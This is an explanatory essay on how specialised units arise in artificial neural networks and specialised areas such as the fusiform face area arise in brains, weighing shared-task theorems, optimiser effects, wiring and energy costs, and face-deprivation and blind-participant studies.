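# Specialisation in artificial neural networks and in brains, and what Hebbian learning explains of it

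## What hidden units and brain areas are, and how specialisation is measured

Specialisation, in brains and in artificial neural networks, is a division of labour in which a part matters for one ability and little for others. The best-known case in the human brain is the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds more strongly when a person looks at a face than at a house or a hand. Similarly, a network that sorts photographs into categories consists of simple numerical elements, some of which give a high output for faces and a low one for most other things. Researchers found both in much the same way, by showing many pictures and recording what responded. They disagree about whether the two findings have the same explanation, and the question is difficult partly because a patch of cortex and an element of a network differ so much in size.

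### Hidden units, layers and training

An artificial neural network computes in layers. The input layer holds the data, for example the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output layer holds the answer, for example a score for each category. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and each element of a hidden layer is a hidden unit. A hidden unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. The most common nonlinearity turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged.

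A unit with the inputs 3, 1 and 2, the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and a bias of −0.4 has a total of 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so it outputs 0.6. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −0.4 and the output is 0. The unit is already a crude detector, active for one pattern of inputs and inactive for another. Units in later layers take such outputs as inputs and can detect more elaborate patterns. The nonlinearity makes this possible, because without it the later units would only compute another weighted sum of the original inputs.

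The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them, usually by gradient descent. The network processes an example, a formula scores the error in its answer, and an algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that in the example above, the error would fall at a rate of 0.8 for each 1.0 increase in output. With a step size of 0.01, each weight grows by 0.008 times its input. The weights become 0.524, −0.992 and 0.266, the bias becomes −0.392, and the same three inputs now produce 0.72. Training repeats this over very many examples.

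Engineers never assign a role to a hidden unit. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a network trained to classify scenes from photographs with no labels for the objects in them. One unit nevertheless became an airplane detector, responding much more strongly to 1,000 pictures of airplanes than to 1,000 pictures of other things.

### Neurons, areas and what a scanner records

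A neuron receives signals from many other cells and sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Its firing rate, in spikes per second, is the closest equivalent in a brain to the output of a hidden unit. An area is a patch of cortex that holds a very large number of neurons. Neuroscientists also use the word "network" for a set of areas, sometimes far apart, that respond to the same kinds of task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) distinguish four such networks: one for language, one for reasoning about other people's minds, one for reasoning about the physical world, and the "multiple demand" network, which formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic draws on.

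To find the language network in a particular person, researchers use a contrast called a localizer. They compare the brain's responses to English sentences with its responses to strings of made-up words such as ZOOD and CRE. The made-up words require much the same visual processing but have no meaning, so areas that respond more to the sentences are responding to language rather than print. According to *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), this contrast reliably identifies areas that language engages and other functions do not. In most people, these areas are mainly in the left hemisphere. In some they are in the right, with no apparent harm to their language, as Han and colleagues note, but the separation of language from other functions is present in virtually every neurotypical brain.

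The scanner in these studies uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen rather than recording neurons directly. It takes these measurements in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which can represent a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* The signal also doesn't follow firing closely. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, describes recordings from the visual system of monkeys in which the blood response stayed at full strength while firing was entirely absent. The response reflected the tissue's input and internal processing more than its output, whereas a hidden unit's number is only its output.

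Pooling on this scale can hide specialisation. fMRI detects a preference only if a substantial number of neurons share it and are clustered together, a limit that *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* describes for work on songbirds. It could therefore miss face neurons scattered thinly among others.

Pooling can also make an area appear to have mixed responses when it does not. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, review a case in which the area seemed to respond strongly to headless bodies as well as faces. The usual voxels measured 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres. With voxels of 1.4 × 1.4 × 2 millimetres, about a ninth of the volume, the response separated into two neighbouring regions, one selective for faces and the other for bodies. In macaques, experimenters used electrodes to record from single neurons in a face patch they had first located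 with fMRI, and 97% of the visually responsive neurons there responded selectively to faces. In that patch, the pooled signal and the individual neurons agree. Extending this result to the human area is reasonable, but it is an inference.

A face unit in an artificial network corresponds to a face neuron in the brain, while the fusiform face area would correspond to a large population of units.

### Selectivity, and why it is weak evidence

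Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit or neuron responds to one kind of input than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience to measure it in networks:

selectivity = (*m*<sub>best</sub> − *m*<sub>rest</sub>) / (*m*<sub>best</sub> + *m*<sub>rest</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>best</sub> is the highest average response to any one category, and *m*<sub>rest</sub> is the average response across all the other categories. Suppose a neuron fires 30 spikes per second for faces, 12 for hands, 10 for houses and 8 for tools. Then *m*<sub>rest</sub> is 10 and the index is 20/40, or 0.5. A neuron that fired only for faces would score 1, and one that fired equally for every category would score 0. Kanwisher and Yovel report that the fusiform face area responds about three times as strongly to faces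 as to houses, even when the two tasks are matched for difficulty. With houses as the only other category, that gives an index of about 0.5.

The index does not measure how strong the response is, so a neuron that fires 3 spikes for faces and 1 for everything else gets the same 0.5. It also depends on which pictures are shown. Kanwisher and Yovel concede that there might always be some untested stimulus, such as armadillos, that produces a stronger response than faces. In practice, the best option is to test many stimuli. In one experiment they cite, which used over 1,000 natural images, the 70 that produced the strongest responses in certain monkey neurons all contained faces.

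Even a high score does not show which feature of a face produces the response. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained artificial networks from scratch to predict how each voxel in the fusiform face area responds to photographs of everyday scenes. Units in these networks became face detectors, which confirms the selectivity. But most of the selectivity remained when they left out every photograph that contained a face. The voxels seem to respond to general visual patterns that are abundant in faces, which counts against the stronger claim in Kanwisher and Yovel's review that the area is specialised for faces as such. The study does not show how the area developed these responses, because the people scanned had been looking at faces all their lives.

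A unit can respond selectively without affecting the network's output. For example, a hidden unit might output 5 for every face and 0 for everything else, but have only zero-weight connections to the next layer. It is perfectly selective for faces, yet deleting it would not change the network's output. Similarly, if ten units carry the same signal, the network can probably do without any one of them.

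Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective units in a network that had not been trained. They used AlexNet, an image network, with random weights. Of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer (counting each position in the image separately), about 250 on average responded significantly more to faces than to scrambled faces and other objects. These units' average selectivity was comparable to that of neurons in the monkey temporal lobe. Baek and colleagues could detect faces from the units' responses, but no later part of the network had been trained to use them.

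### Ablation and double dissociation

Ablation directly tests whether a network uses particular units. The experimenter disables the units, or replaces their outputs, and measures which abilities get worse. Ablation is the counterpart of a brain lesion but is far more exact, since a stroke or injury usually destroys much more tissue than a single functional region.

When Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095), and losing many of the highly selective units made hardly any difference. This may be partly because they measured the network's overall performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that losing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but finds significant damage to a few categories. Selectivity predicts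 damage to the worst-hit category better, but still not strongly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that, by this measure, some highly selective units were critical for a category and many were unimportant.

An ablation replaces a unit's output with another number, and the choice of number affects the result. Zero is the obvious choice, but according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), zeros can push a network's activity outside its normal range, so that performance drops even if the unit did not matter. Yet Morcos and colleagues found that in their image networks, substituting a unit's average output reduced performance more than substituting zero. Han and colleagues substitute the same unit's output on a slightly altered version of the problem, which at least keeps the number realistic.

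The damage from ablating selected units also needs to be compared with the damage from ablating random ones. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used localizers from brain research to find the units in language models that responded most to social reasoning or to hard arithmetic. Ablating the top 1% did no more damage to the matching abilities than ablating random units. Without that control, any drop in accuracy would have looked like evidence of specialisation. Even with a control, ablating single units shows only whether a trained network relies on their selectivity. As *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out, it doesn't show whether the network had to develop that selectivity to perform well.

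In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another part impairs B and spares A. This rules out the explanation that one function is simply harder than the other. If we knew only that damage to one part impairs face recognition and spares object recognition, faces might just be harder to recognise, so that face recognition fails first in any damaged visual system. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for separate machinery and treat selectivity as a proxy for it.

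The case for specialised face processing meets that standard. A few people with prosopagnosia caused by brain damage cannot recognise faces but have no discernible trouble with other objects. Another patient, CK, recognised faces normally but had severe difficulty recognising objects. CK had collected toy soldiers and could no longer tell them apart, which makes it hard to explain face recognition as ordinary visual expertise. These cases alone do not identify the tissue responsible. Kanwisher and Yovel add that the critical site of damage in prosopagnosia lies very close to the fusiform face area, and that electrically stimulating face-selective sites in the same part of the brain can leave a patient briefly unable to identify faces.

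### What "grouped by function" can mean

Units or neurons can form a group because they are active together, because the same task needs them, or because they lie near each other. All three are true of the fusiform face area, so they are easy to confuse. In artificial networks, a group can meet some of these criteria without the others. In Baek and colleagues' untrained network, some units are active together for faces, but no task depends on them. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that when similarly tuned units in a trained image network were silenced, the damage to recognition could be predicted from the units' responses, wherever in the network they lay.

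The position of a unit within an ordinary fully connected layer has no meaning, because swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights does not change what the network computes. Position does matter in a brain, so topography, the arrangement in which neurons with similar functions lie near each other, needs its own explanation. Modules that are wired separately do not necessarily specialise in different functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks out of distinct modules and found that the modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when resources were limited.

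### Three views of the likeness

One view is that networks and brains specialise in similar ways because they perform the same tasks. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on faces and objects separate the two, and conjecture that optimisation has produced the same separation in brains. A rival view holds that brains specialise for physical reasons that networks lack, such as the energy that firing uses and the space that connections take up. Others, including Saha and colleagues, think single units are the wrong thing to compare, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things and the division of labour may lie in combinations of units. The disagreement is partly about whether networks without energy or wiring constraints still divide their work as brains do, and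 at what level to look for the division. It also concerns whether gradient descent has effects like those of the Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides of it are active together, and how much can be inferred from a network's likeness to the brain if the network has not yet been tested by ablation.

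## The view that shared tasks produce shared specialisation

Supporters of the first view argue that evolution, which shaped brains, and gradient descent, which trains networks, both search for systems that do a task well. If the task is hard enough to leave few good solutions, both searches should find similar ones, including similar divisions of labour. Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why fins that evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals are alike, since few shapes push efficiently against water.

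### Hard tasks and small sets of solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it, and the more alike any two of those systems are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. They contrast telling apart two simple shapes on a plain grey background with sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories. The first task is so easy that very different networks could do it, and there is no reason to expect any of them to resemble a visual system. The second is much harder because the same object looks different from every angle and distance, and a network that succeeds has had to solve much the same problem as a primate's visual system.

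Cao and Yamins count task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. By this definition, A has no more solutions than B, and they concede that the principle is a tautology. It remains open whether a real task, such as recognising objects, is hard enough to leave only similar solutions. A task can have few solutions that still differ widely. For example, every number from −10 to 10 satisfies *x*² ≤ 100, while only −10 and 10 satisfy *x*² = 100, but those two are as far apart as any pair in the larger set.

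The main evidence that object recognition is hard enough to produce shared specialisation comes from networks trained only to classify photographs. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a layer's outputs to the responses of a recorded neuron, then check whether the sum predicts the neuron's responses to new pictures. Cao and Yamins report that these networks predicted neurons in the monkey visual system better than any earlier model, although they were trained without brain data. Early layers best predicted V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and late layers best predicted the inferior temporal cortex, which provides the most processed signals used in object recognition. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers from the wrong stage all did worse. An idealised model that was given the correct category of every object also did worse than the networks that had to compute it from pixels,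 which suggests that the networks' computation itself is similar to the brain's.

This is good evidence that the task shapes the inner layers. But because a weighted sum can mix hundreds of units, the evidence shows that a layer and a brain area carry similar information, not that any unit resembles any neuron. Researchers also dispute how much the prediction scores mean. Cao and Yamins themselves expect two solutions to be alike only in the respects that matter for the task, and they allow that some features of brains come from energy limits, development or historical accident. For example, an ancestor may have evolved one of several adequate arrangements and passed it on. We would then have no reason to expect a network trained on the same task to share it.

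### How a nonlinearity ties the units of two networks together

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the informal principle into theorems about single units. They define two degrees of likeness between layers:

- **Weak alignment** means that an affine map converts one layer's activity into the other's. Each number in the second layer equals a weighted sum of the numbers in the first, plus a constant, with the same weights for every input. The map must not lose information.
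- **Strong alignment** means that each unit in one layer has its own counterpart in the other, with the same total up to a scale factor.

If one network has a face unit and another spreads the same information over fifty units, the two can be weakly but not strongly aligned. The claim that networks share specialised units therefore requires strong alignment. Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, weak alignment in two successive layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one.

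The link is the nonlinearity. Suppose network A has a layer of two units whose totals before the nonlinearity are *p* and *q*. In network B, the two totals are (*p* + *q*)/√2 and (*q* − *p*)/√2, which is A's pair rotated by 45 degrees. At this stage the layers are weakly aligned, since each total in one layer is a weighted sum of the totals in the other. Both networks then turn negative totals into zero, which creates a kink, a sudden change of slope, wherever a total passes through zero. On a plot of *p* against *q*, A's kinks lie on the two axes and B's lie on the two diagonals.

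Three inputs are enough to show that no affine map can now convert A's outputs into B's:

| Input | A's totals | A's outputs | B's totals | B's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2.83, −1.41 | 2.83, 0 |
| Second | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 | 2.83, 0 |
| Third | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2.83, 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41 |

An affine map always sends a midpoint to a midpoint. A's second output lies halfway between its first and third. If an affine map took A's outputs to B's, B's second output would therefore lie halfway between B's first and third, at 2.83 and 0.71, but it is at 2.83 and 0.

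The next layer cannot remove the mismatch, because weighted sums of A's outputs have kinks only where those outputs do. If that layer gives any weight to B's units, its totals have kinks on the diagonals in B and on the axes in A, so the two versions cannot be weakly aligned. The networks can agree in both layers only if their kinks fall on the same lines. Two totals that are zero along the same line are multiples of each other, so the units match.

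The proof covers only units whose nonlinearity makes a difference. If a unit's total is positive for every input in the task, its output never bends, and if its outgoing weights are all zero, nothing later depends on the bend. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit "used" when the inputs fall on both sides of its kink and the next layer takes its output into account. They write *m* for the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design could do the task to a given standard, and *d* for the number of units in the layer. When the two successive layers are exactly weakly aligned,

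matched share of units ≥ *m* / *d*

If the task requires 40 of 400 units, only those 40, or 10%, are guaranteed to have counterparts. If it requires 320, the guaranteed share rises to 80%.

Yamins and Nayebi do not measure *m* for any real network, but argue that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high. Layers in standard image networks are fairly narrow for the variety of pictures they handle, and language models keep improving as they grow, so the extra units seem to be useful. This argument is plausible but indirect, because a network can benefit from extra units without needing nearly all of them. The ablation experiments in which losing a single unit barely changed overall accuracy also suggest some spare capacity. Yamins and Nayebi propose to estimate *m*/*d* by pruning layers or retraining networks with narrower ones.

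Even a complete match would leave part of the first view unproved. Two networks could share a unit that responds to faces, wheels and printed text, and this would count as strong alignment even though the unit has no single function. The theorem also ignores duplicates, so it does not determine how many units respond to faces. Inferring shared specialisation from matching units requires the further assumption that the task favours units with a single function.

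### Working backwards from the output

The first theorem assumes that two layers are already weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi use a second result, which they call zippering, to explain why the layers would be. The name comes from a pattern that they and colleagues had already found in image networks trained from different random weights. The networks' activity was close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity, less similar after it, and more similar again once the next layer's weights were applied. A plot of their similarity therefore rises and falls like the teeth of a zip.

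The zippering theorem works backwards from the output to the input. It starts with two networks whose last layers are weakly aligned. If the layers just before them differed in a way that mattered, the nonlinearity would carry the difference forward and the last layers would disagree. Those earlier layers must therefore match, unit for unit, and the same reasoning applies to each layer before them. This fills the gap in the informal principle, which implies that few solutions remain but not that they are alike.

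The theorem requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit's contribution duplicates or cancels those of others. The weights must also avoid certain exceptional combinations, such as those where layers transform the activity and then exactly undo the change. Yamins and Nayebi prove that these combinations are vanishingly rare among all possible weights, but training does not pick evenly from all the possibilities. They see no reason why it would favour the exceptions, though they leave the question open.

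Identical answers are not enough to start the process, either. Two networks can name every photograph correctly and still give different scores to the wrong categories, in which case their last layers are only roughly aligned. For such cases Yamins and Nayebi prove an approximate version:

matched share ≥ 1 − *e*² × (*L*₁² × *L*₂² × …) / ((1 − *θ*)² × *d*)

Here *e* is the mismatch in the last layer, *θ* is how accurate a match must be to count (1 is perfect), and each *L* limits how much the mismatch can grow going back one layer. With layers of 400 units, *e* = 0.2, *θ* = 0.9 and every *L* = 2, the guaranteed share is 96% one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back. Four layers back the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. If every *L* were 1, the guarantee would not weaken. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for any standard design,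 so nobody yet knows how far back the guarantee reaches in a real network.

They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable when both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task. But neither brains nor large models are known to be minimal. Cao and Yamins had advised researchers to use networks only just large enough for the task, and today's large models are not chosen that way. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal circuits in brains because they save energy. If so, the argument from shared tasks depends on energy limits, which are among the physical constraints that the rival view treats as the real explanation.

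The networks must also have similar architectures. The proofs concern stacks of layers with particular nonlinearities, whereas the cortex has many feedback connections and its neurons communicate in spikes. Yamins and Nayebi have partly relaxed this condition. In one extension, the counterparts of a layer's units can lie across several neighbouring layers of the other network. They also expect the main ideas to carry over to recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the same units. They cite an experiment that supports the general principle, in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained recurrent networks more similar, even as their weights became more different.

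### Testing whether the same axes recur

Researchers can check directly, without relying on the theorems, whether similar units appear in different systems. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes two hypotheses. Under the "arbitrary basis hypothesis", separately trained networks arrive at the same overall geometry of activity, but each spreads it over its units differently. Under the "convergent basis hypothesis", the individual units also come to respond alike.

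De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, describe a procedure from earlier work on vision and hearing that distinguishes the two. The experimenter presents the same stimuli to two systems, uses some of the stimuli to pair each unit of one system with the most strongly correlated unit of the other, and uses the rest to measure how well the pairs agree. The experimenter then rotates one system's activity at random, as in the example of networks A and B, and repeats both steps. Rotation preserves all the information and every distance between responses, so if the choice of units were arbitrary, the agreement would stay the same. If the agreement falls, the original units lie along privileged axes, which are directions of activity that coincide with single units and recur from one system to another.

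*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) applied tests of this kind to several types of brain recording and to image and sound networks. It found axes that were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. The match between brains and networks is the most important result for the first view, since people and networks share neither ancestry nor materials. In the fMRI recordings, though, each brain "axis" is a voxel, so the comparison matches a single network unit with the average of a large population of neurons.

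Some units in one network have no counterpart in another. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, compared two copies of an image network trained from different random weights, with a method that can leave units unpaired. For a sample of units, they also generated the image that most excited each one. Paired units' images were nearly identical in the best-matched tenth but differed in the worst-matched tenth. Rotation lowered the agreement even when only the best-matched units were kept. This fits a theory in which only some units must match, although the experiment did not measure how many the task required.

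In language models the effect is much weaker. De Varda and colleagues tested 12 models from six families on 627 sentences. Matched units in different models had an average correlation of 0.27, which fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 comparisons. When they matched the models to voxels in the language areas of people reading the same sentences, rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. They then searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it scored higher than the models' own units in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. In vision, they report, the models' own units come much closer to the best achievable match. They suggest that language may require each unit to take part in more functions at once, but have not tested this.

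The preference for particular axes is mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues tracked pairs of models in five sizes through training. At the start, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003 over rotated ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. By the end, the advantage was 0.014. If the architecture alone caused this advantage, it would have been present before training began.

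### Nonlinearity, optimiser or economy

Privileged axes may have causes other than shared tasks. People might respond consistently to faces, places and food because these things matter in human life. But *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks for which faces and food have no such importance also develop units selective for categories.

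Srivastava and colleagues tested the explanation that the theorems rest on, that nonlinearities make some axes better than others for the task. They trained 180 small networks to sort images into ten categories. Some were also trained to match the axes of a reference network, and others to differ from them as much as possible. For every layer tested, the networks trained to match classified more accurately than those trained to differ, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. This supports the explanation but is not conclusive. The measure of alignment reflects the activity of the whole layer as well as single units, so the penalty for similarity may have pushed networks away from useful information as well as useful axes. A network rewarded for copying a good solution may also do better for reasons unrelated to its axes.

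Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, raise a more serious difficulty. They studied several image networks, including transformers, the design most language models use. A transformer keeps a running total, called the residual stream, to which each block adds its results. The blocks contain nonlinear units, but no nonlinearity acts separately on each number in the total. The kink argument therefore gives no reason to expect those numbers to line up with anything in particular.

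Robinson and Bonner predicted one person's fMRI responses to photographs from each network's activity, then kept only the units that contributed most and predicted the responses again. If a few specialised units carry most of the relevant information, accuracy should fall less in the original network than in a randomly rotated copy. This happened in some of the transformers, and in a few the original units did as well as principal components, the axes chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. Among transformers of the same design, those that learned without labels or from captioned images showed more specialisation than those trained to classify. The evidence comes from only one brain, and a few units with unusually large outputs could also explain the result. However, de Varda and colleagues also found a small but consistent effect in the residual stream of language models,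 so this experiment is not the only evidence of the problem.

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi's theorems predict privileged axes inside the blocks but not in the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi cite an earlier failure to find such axes in vision transformers as consistent with this. They can fairly reply that their conditions for privileged axes are sufficient, not necessary, so an effect elsewhere does not refute the theorems. Differences between networks trained with different methods are also unsurprising, because those networks are solving different tasks. De Varda and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results, which is that a number in the residual stream may inherit the preferences of a few nonlinear units if it receives most of its input from them. No one has yet shown that this happens. Unless it does, the theorems cannot explain the effect, and something other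 than the nonlinearity must be able to produce privileged axes.

One candidate, proposed both by Robinson and Bonner and by de Varda and colleagues, is the optimiser, the rule that converts error gradients into changes in weights. Plain gradient descent does not favour single units. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately, using that weight's recent gradients. If the gradient is 3 for one weight and 4 for another, plain gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 4, whereas Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If the axes are rotated so that the whole gradient, of size 5, lies along one of them, plain gradient descent takes the same step as before. Adam takes a different step, moving only along that axis, which is the 3-to-4 direction in the original axes. The choice of axes therefore affects how Adam learns, even in a layer with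 no nonlinearity.

Neither group tested the optimiser's role in these results. If the optimiser is the cause, that would mostly complement the shared-task view. Adam could explain why useful features settle on single units, but two networks would have matching units only if they had also learned the same features, and a shared task is the obvious reason for that. An optimiser effect would still weaken the inference from matching units to the theorems, because the same matches could arise without the kinks.

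A third explanation is that privileged axes are economical. Khosla and colleagues report that the axes found in brains and image networks need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. De Varda and colleagues found a related advantage in language models. When they predicted linguistic features from a layer's activity, the predictions depended more heavily on a few units with the original axes than with rotated ones. They suggest that this keeps different computations from interfering with one another, but did not test it. Standard training doesn't penalise active units or long connections, so saving energy and wiring cannot be why these networks develop privileged axes, though it may be part of the reason that brains do.

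## The view that brains specialise for physical reasons that artificial networks lack

On the physical view, brains have specialised areas because of limits that standard training does not impose on artificial networks. Neurons take up space, the fibres connecting them have length, every spike uses energy, and development lays out part of the cortex before learning begins. Someone who holds this view can accept that trained networks contain face units and still doubt that those units and the fusiform face area have a common cause.

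### Wiring, energy and cell types

A long nerve fibre takes up more tissue and uses more energy than a short one. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) measures this cost for the neurons that process a fruit fly's vision:

total wiring length = sum over connected pairs of (distance between the two cell bodies × number of synapses between them)

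A synapse is a contact through which one neuron passes signals to another. Suppose four neurons sit in a row, 1 millimetre apart, and two respond to faces and two to places. Each pair of the same kind shares 10 synapses, and each pair of different kinds shares 1. If every synapse needs its own fibre between the two neurons, the order face, face, place, place takes 28 millimetres of fibre. Alternating the two kinds takes 46 millimetres, or 64% more, for the same connections. According to *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025), this saving in fibre length is a leading explanation of why neurons with similar responses cluster together.

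The formula has no counterpart in an ordinary network layer. A weight has a size but no length, and a unit's position has no meaning, so no arrangement of the units makes the connections shorter.

The example assumes that face neurons exist and connect mainly to one another, so it explains why they are neighbours but not why they respond to faces. The energy used by firing might explain that. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so a code in which few neurons fire is useful. If 100 neurons distinguish 100 categories and each responds to only one, a single neuron fires for each picture, compared with 50 on average if each responds to half the categories.

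But neurons also take resources to build and maintain, which favours using fewer, less specialised ones. Seven neurons that are either on or off have 128 possible patterns, enough for all 100 categories, with three or four neurons usually active at a time and none selective for a single category. Whether saving resources favours specialised neurons therefore depends on how much spikes use compared with building and maintaining neurons.

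Unlike most artificial networks, brains also vary in physical structure from area to area. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) contrasts the primary visual cortex, where the fourth of the six cell layers is especially dense, with an area for visual motion, where the fifth and sixth layers are thick. Seol, an independent researcher, argues that different functions need different structures, and that repeating one kind of block, as a transformer does, is a basic mistake in AI design. Anatomists have mapped such differences between brain areas for more than a century, but the differences alone do not establish that a function needs its particular structure. Seol concedes that cell architecture only narrows down what an area might compute, and transformers handle text, images and sound with the same kind of block.

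### What is in place before learning

In newborn macaques, neighbouring parts of the visual cortex already respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, an arrangement called retinotopy. Face patches form later, over the first five or six months. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested whether face patches would develop in macaques that had never seen a face.

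Staff in welders' masks raised three macaques by hand. They played with the monkeys several times a day and kept them behind a curtain, where they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. The three monkeys saw no faces except in brief test sessions that began after the first three months. Four control monkeys grew up among other monkeys, and all had stable face patches by 200 days. In the deprived monkeys, face-selective responses were weak, inconsistent or absent. Arcaro and colleagues also compared the pattern of face responses from one scan to the next, excluding voxels that preferred objects. The average correlation was 0.72 for the control monkeys and 0.02 for the deprived ones.

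The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex looked normal. They had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their retinotopic maps closely matched those of the controls. In photographs that contained both faces and hands, the deprived monkeys looked more at the hands, while the controls looked more at the faces, even before they had face patches.

Arcaro and colleagues infer that the innate layout is a map of the visual field, with no area reserved for faces. Young monkeys learn that faces matter and look straight at them, so images of faces land on the fovea, the centre of the retina, and activate the part of the map that represents it. This activity strengthens connections there, while short connections and competition between inputs keep similarly tuned neurons together.

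One objection is that the monkeys were born with a face area that withered from disuse. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found a face-selective area at birth. The earliest "face" regions, in infants a few months old, respond more strongly to faces than to scenes, but just as strongly to objects as to faces. They add that an innate face area that appears only after experience of faces would be almost impossible to distinguish from a learned one. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out withering. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that even after the deprived monkeys could see faces, their face regions never became as strong as normal ones. A critical period early in life could explain this, whether experience is needed to form the area or to maintain one that is present at birth.

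A similar experiment on a network had a different result. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture that contained a face from AlexNet's training set. The network still developed face-selective units, although they were less specific to faces, and it was not significantly worse at telling faces from other things or from one another. The two experiments measured different things, so they don't show that monkeys need to see faces and networks do not. Xu and colleagues looked for selective units, whereas Arcaro and colleagues looked for patches large enough for a scanner to detect. The deprived monkeys clearly lacked clusters of face neurons, which AlexNet doesn't have either, but they may have had scattered face neurons that fMRI would miss.

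Studies of blind people suggest that the location of face responses does not depend on sight. Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues scanned people born blind while they handled 3D-printed faces and other objects (*Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, 2020). In individual participants, the lateral fusiform gyrus, where the face area lies in sighted people, responded selectively to the faces. According to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*, the study had 15 blind participants, the other objects included hands, chairs and mazes, and the face responses were about as strong as those of sighted people who did the same task by touch.

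These participants had never had foveal input, which is a problem for any account that relies on the fovea. Ratan Murty and colleagues also tested whether the area prefers curved shapes, and found that it responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes. They then looked at how closely activity in each person's face area followed activity elsewhere in the brain, and trained a model to predict the location of the face responses from this "connectivity fingerprint". A model trained on sighted people accurately predicted the location in blind people, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that long-range connections determine where the area forms. However, they measured correlated activity in people who had already developed the area, so the results do not show that the connections came first.

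Experiments with sound support the basic finding. In *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017), 14 people born blind listened to natural sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects, and responses in their lower visual cortex differed by category. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, taught people blind from an early age to recognise schematic faces that a device had converted into sound, and found that the left face area responded preferentially to them. But blind people's responses still differ from sighted people's. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* compares 20 people born blind with 28 sighted people. Responses to faces and to written language occupied separate parts of the left visual cortex in the sighted group, while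 responses to faces and language overlapped there in the blind group.

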